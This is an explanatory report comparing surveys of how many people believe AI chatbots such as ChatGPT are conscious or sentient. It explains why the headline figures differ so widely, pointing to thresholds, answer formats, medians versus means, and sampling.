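People who talk to chatbots every day are a small part of any national sample, and the Institute has studied them separately. Manoli and colleagues surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT or the companion app Replika, and presented a preliminary version of the work at a computing conference in 2025. According to Pauketat, they aimed to characterise "digital companionship" as a new kind of relationship between humans and AI, and compared the attitudes of the two groups of users.

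Manoli and colleagues' results can't show how common belief in chatbot sentience is among chatbot users in general, because they selected heavy users and because people can be attached to a chatbot without believing it is sentient.

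## How widespread is the belief, and why do the figures differ so much?

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked US adults and AI researchers for the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers, and the means were 16% and 12%. These probabilities are easier to interpret than ratings of ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, because someone who answers 5% thinks that AI is probably not conscious.

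### What the gap between median and mean reveals

The public sample consisted of 825 people from Prolific, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Dreksler and colleagues recruited AI researchers by emailing people who had published in leading AI venues in 2022. Of those who received the invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part. The invitation mentioned only that the survey was about AI, so it should not have attracted mainly people with strong views on consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues told both groups that subjective experience means experiencing the world from one's own point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

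About half of each group gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100. The others named the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The figures for current AI therefore come from only 368 members of the public and 265 researchers.

The median answer was 5%, so at least half of the public answered 5% or lower. The mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave much higher answers. At least a quarter of the public answered 0%, and at least three-quarters answered 25% or less, so the top quarter must have averaged at least 35% to bring the mean up to 16%. The mean is therefore a poor description of both the majority, who thought conscious AI very unlikely, and the minority who took it seriously.

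The researchers' answers were even more skewed. Three-quarters of the researchers gave 10% or less, so the top quarter must have averaged at least 39%. Researchers were generally more dismissive than the public, but they too included a minority who thought AI might well be conscious already.

Both groups expected the odds to rise. The public's median estimate was 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, and the researchers' median estimates were 25% and 70%.

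### How one population can produce several headlines

Imagine that 100 people give the following probabilities that AI is conscious.

| Probability | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33 |
| 5% | 25 |
| 10% | 14 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 80% | 8 |

The same 100 people's answers can be summarised accurately in different ways. Of the 100, 67 see some chance that AI is conscious. The median estimate of that chance is 5%, and the mean is 16%. The share of "believers" is 42% with a cut-off of 10% and 28% with a cut-off of 25%. Only 8 people think AI is more likely than not to be conscious, and another 8 think the odds are even.

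These invented answers have the same median and quartiles as the real answers from Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, and almost the same mean. The real median and lower quartile imply that between 50% and 75% of people gave a figure above zero. Dreksler and colleagues could therefore have reported that most people see some chance that AI is conscious, but instead they reported that the public thinks it unlikely.

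The example only shows how a count of everyone above the minimum can reach 67% in a mostly sceptical population. It does not reconstruct Colombatto and Fleming's data. Their respondents rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, not the probability that it was conscious.

### The surveys side by side

| Study | Date | Sample | Question | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute | Nov–Dec 2021 | 1,232 US adults | Are any existing robots/AIs sentient? | Yes, no, not sure | 18% yes |
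| Sentience Institute | Spring 2023 | 1,169 US adults | Same | Same | 19% yes, 39% not sure |
| Sentience Institute | Mid-2023 | 1,099 US adults | Is ChatGPT sentient? | Same | 10% yes, 37% not sure |
| Colombatto and Fleming | July 2023 | 300 US residents | How capable is ChatGPT of conscious experience? | Rating from 1 to 100 | 67% above 1, mean 25.6 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 368 US adults (Prolific) | How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | Probability | Median 5%, mean 16% |
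| Colombatto and colleagues | July–Aug 2024 | 410 US adults (Prolific) | How capable is ChatGPT of conscious experience? | Rating from 1 to 100 | 57% above 1, mean 21.5 |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Late 2024 | 1,099 US adults | Are any existing robots/AIs sentient? | Yes, no, not sure | 17% yes, 38% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Late 2024 | 1,510 US adults (Prolific) | Same | Same | 11% yes, 25% not sure |

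The widest gap is between two mid-2023 surveys of Americans about ChatGPT, which produced figures of 67% and 10%. Neither the date nor the chatbot can explain the gap.

Much of the gap comes from the "not sure" option, which 37% of people chose in the Sentience Institute's survey. On Colombatto and Fleming's 100-point scale, most of these people would probably have picked a number above 1, which counted as attributing some consciousness to ChatGPT. If all of them had, the Institute's figure would have risen from 10% to 47%.

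That leaves a gap of about 20 points. Some people who answer "no" when asked whether ChatGPT is sentient would presumably rate it at 5 or 10 out of 100, because "no" can mean "very probably not". The gap may therefore come mostly from where researchers set the threshold for counting someone as a believer, though differences between the samples could also contribute.

The right threshold depends on what the figure is for. The share who chose the minimum measures how many people completely rule out a conscious ChatGPT. For belief in the ordinary sense, the threshold should be higher. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, far above the 5% chance they gave of AI having subjective experience in 2024.

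### ChatGPT, AI in general and the choice of words

In the Institute's 2023 supplement, twice as many respondents believed in AI sentience when the question covered all AI as when it covered only ChatGPT. This makes Colombatto and Fleming's 67% harder to explain, because they asked about ChatGPT.

People may also picture something different now when they hear "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction. If fewer people now picture a humanoid robot, the Institute's question about "robots/AIs" may measure opinions about chatbots more closely than it did in 2021. The word "robots" could still make some people think of machines with bodies.

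The choice between "sentient" and "conscious" probably matters less than the answer format. Since a being can be conscious without being sentient, questions about sentience should produce lower figures. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that people may answer more sceptically when a survey emphasises pleasure or pain. The 2024 ratings of ChatGPT fit this, averaging 21.5 for consciousness but only 12 for states such as happiness and fear. A difference of that size could explain only part of the 57-point gap between the surveys.

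### Who answers the surveys

How participants are recruited can change the result even when the question stays the same, as the Institute's two samples from late 2024 show. If Prolific participants are generally more sceptical, Dreksler and colleagues' figures and the 57% for ChatGPT in 2024 may be lower than they would have been in a national sample.

Colombatto and Fleming's 2023 respondents were also unusually familiar with ChatGPT. In their sample, 57% had used it and 3% had never heard of it. In the same month, Pew Research Center found that only 18% of US adults had used it and 27% had never heard of it. More frequent users rated ChatGPT as more conscious, so a sample with fewer users might have produced a figure below 67%. But the Institute's comparison suggests the opposite, since its more experienced sample contained fewer believers. The difference in familiarity makes 67% a doubtful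 estimate for the whole country, but doesn't show how far off it is or in which direction.

The direct evidence from 2023 and 2024 therefore suggests that about one in ten US adults would say ChatGPT is sentient, and between one in ten and one in five would say some AI is. Dreksler and colleagues' results are consistent with this range, since no more than a quarter of their public respondents put the probability above 25%. A much larger group, probably more than half, would not rule out that AI is conscious.

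### Surveys outside the United States

The Polish survey's figure of 74% is based on the same low threshold as Colombatto and Fleming's 67%. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public participation in decisions about AI, put seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious".

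This question combines two very different experiences, feeling that a chatbot has understood one's mood and suspecting that it is conscious. A person can have the first without the second, and either may be a passing impression rather than a belief. When CIP asked what had given people the impression, some of the answers were about usefulness. Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 45 participants agreed with the explanation that the AI "was able to give the feedback I expected", and 38 agreed with one about its choice of tasks.

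CIP nevertheless describes the result in stronger terms elsewhere, as beliefs that the question did not ask about. *How the World Lives with AI* says that one in three people "believe that their AI might be conscious", and *People are relying on AI for emotional support* says that one in three believe their AI "showed consciousness at some point".

Agnew also describes a sharp cultural divide, with people in Arabic-speaking regions rejecting AI consciousness and people in Southern Europe more open to it. The result comes from 1,023 people in 70 countries, an average of about 15 per country, so the comparison is too weak to rank countries or regions with any confidence.

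### Commercial polls and polls from 2026

A widely shared figure for young people comes from EduBirdie, a company that writes papers for students. Al-Sibai reports in *A Staggering Number of Gen Z Think AI Is Already Conscious* that EduBirdie surveyed 2,000 members of Generation Z (people born between 1997 and 2012), of whom 25% said AI was already conscious and 52% said it was not yet conscious but would be.

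EduBirdie sells to students, so it has a commercial interest in a striking result about young people and AI. Al-Sibai's article does not explain how EduBirdie found its respondents, whether it defined "conscious" or whether people could say they were unsure. If the main choice was between "already" and "not yet", the wording would have suggested that AI will be conscious eventually. Even if the 25% is accurate, it is only slightly above the 17–20% for US adults of all ages, so it is weak evidence that young people differ much from older people. In the Polish survey, older respondents were only slightly more sceptical.

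Polls from 2026 contain little on belief in chatbot consciousness, even when they are about emotional relationships with AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a YouGov survey, conducted in May, of 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. None of the 80 questions was about whether AI is conscious or sentient. The closest were about whether AI "understands me as a person", "cares about my well-being" and can think and reason. People who agree that a chatbot "cares" may mean only that it gives kind answers. When asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% of these users called AI just a tool, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante.

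### Has belief grown with chatbot use?

Americans use chatbots much more now than when researchers ran most of these surveys. Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% who had ever used one in August 2024. The growth is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the 2024 figure includes people who had tried a chatbot once and given up.

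*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an even higher figure, with 65% of US adults saying in May 2026 that they had used an LLM in the past week. Pew's 49% should be the larger number because it counts all users, not just weekly ones, and three months of growth is unlikely to explain the difference. The surveys probably differed in whom they reached or in what respondents counted as using an LLM. If poll results differ this much on something people did in the past week, a difference of a few points between surveys of belief in conscious AI means little.

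Researchers disagree about whether belief is rising, and the surveys offer little evidence that it is. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes "a growing public readiness to attribute conscious character to current technology" and mentions the finding that about 20% of US adults think sentient AI is already here, but a single percentage cannot show growth. The Institute's figure hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, and the share who rated ChatGPT above the minimum fell between 2023 and 2024. The best evidence of growth is the small rise in the Institute's mind perception ratings between 2021 and 2023.

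These data stop at the end of 2024, however. The share of believers could have risen since then as chatbots became more capable, or fallen as they became ordinary tools.

### Are forum members typical believers?

The United States has roughly 267 million adults, so 17% of them is about 45 million people. Even the 10% who said that ChatGPT was sentient would be about 27 million. If a forum had 100,000 members, all American adults who believed in sentient AI, it would include about one in 450 of the 45 million. A national survey of 1,099 people would be expected to include fewer than one member of that forum.

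Almost everyone who says "yes" in a survey is therefore outside such forums. Many have probably given the subject little thought, and some aren't thinking of chatbots when they answer. Forum members have sought out a place to discuss the subject, and those who post have made their views public. Even if most members are believers, they are likely to be more interested in the subject than the average believer, and they may be more certain and have spent more time with chatbots.

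People who use chatbots for companionship are not typical believers either. In Pew's 2026 survey, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots this way, while 17% in the Institute's 2024 survey thought that sentient AI exists. Even if every companion user believed this, they would make up less than a quarter of a group that size. Researchers who study posts about romantic partners or spiritual awakenings may learn a lot about the people who write them, but they can't assume that the millions of other believers have had similar experiences.
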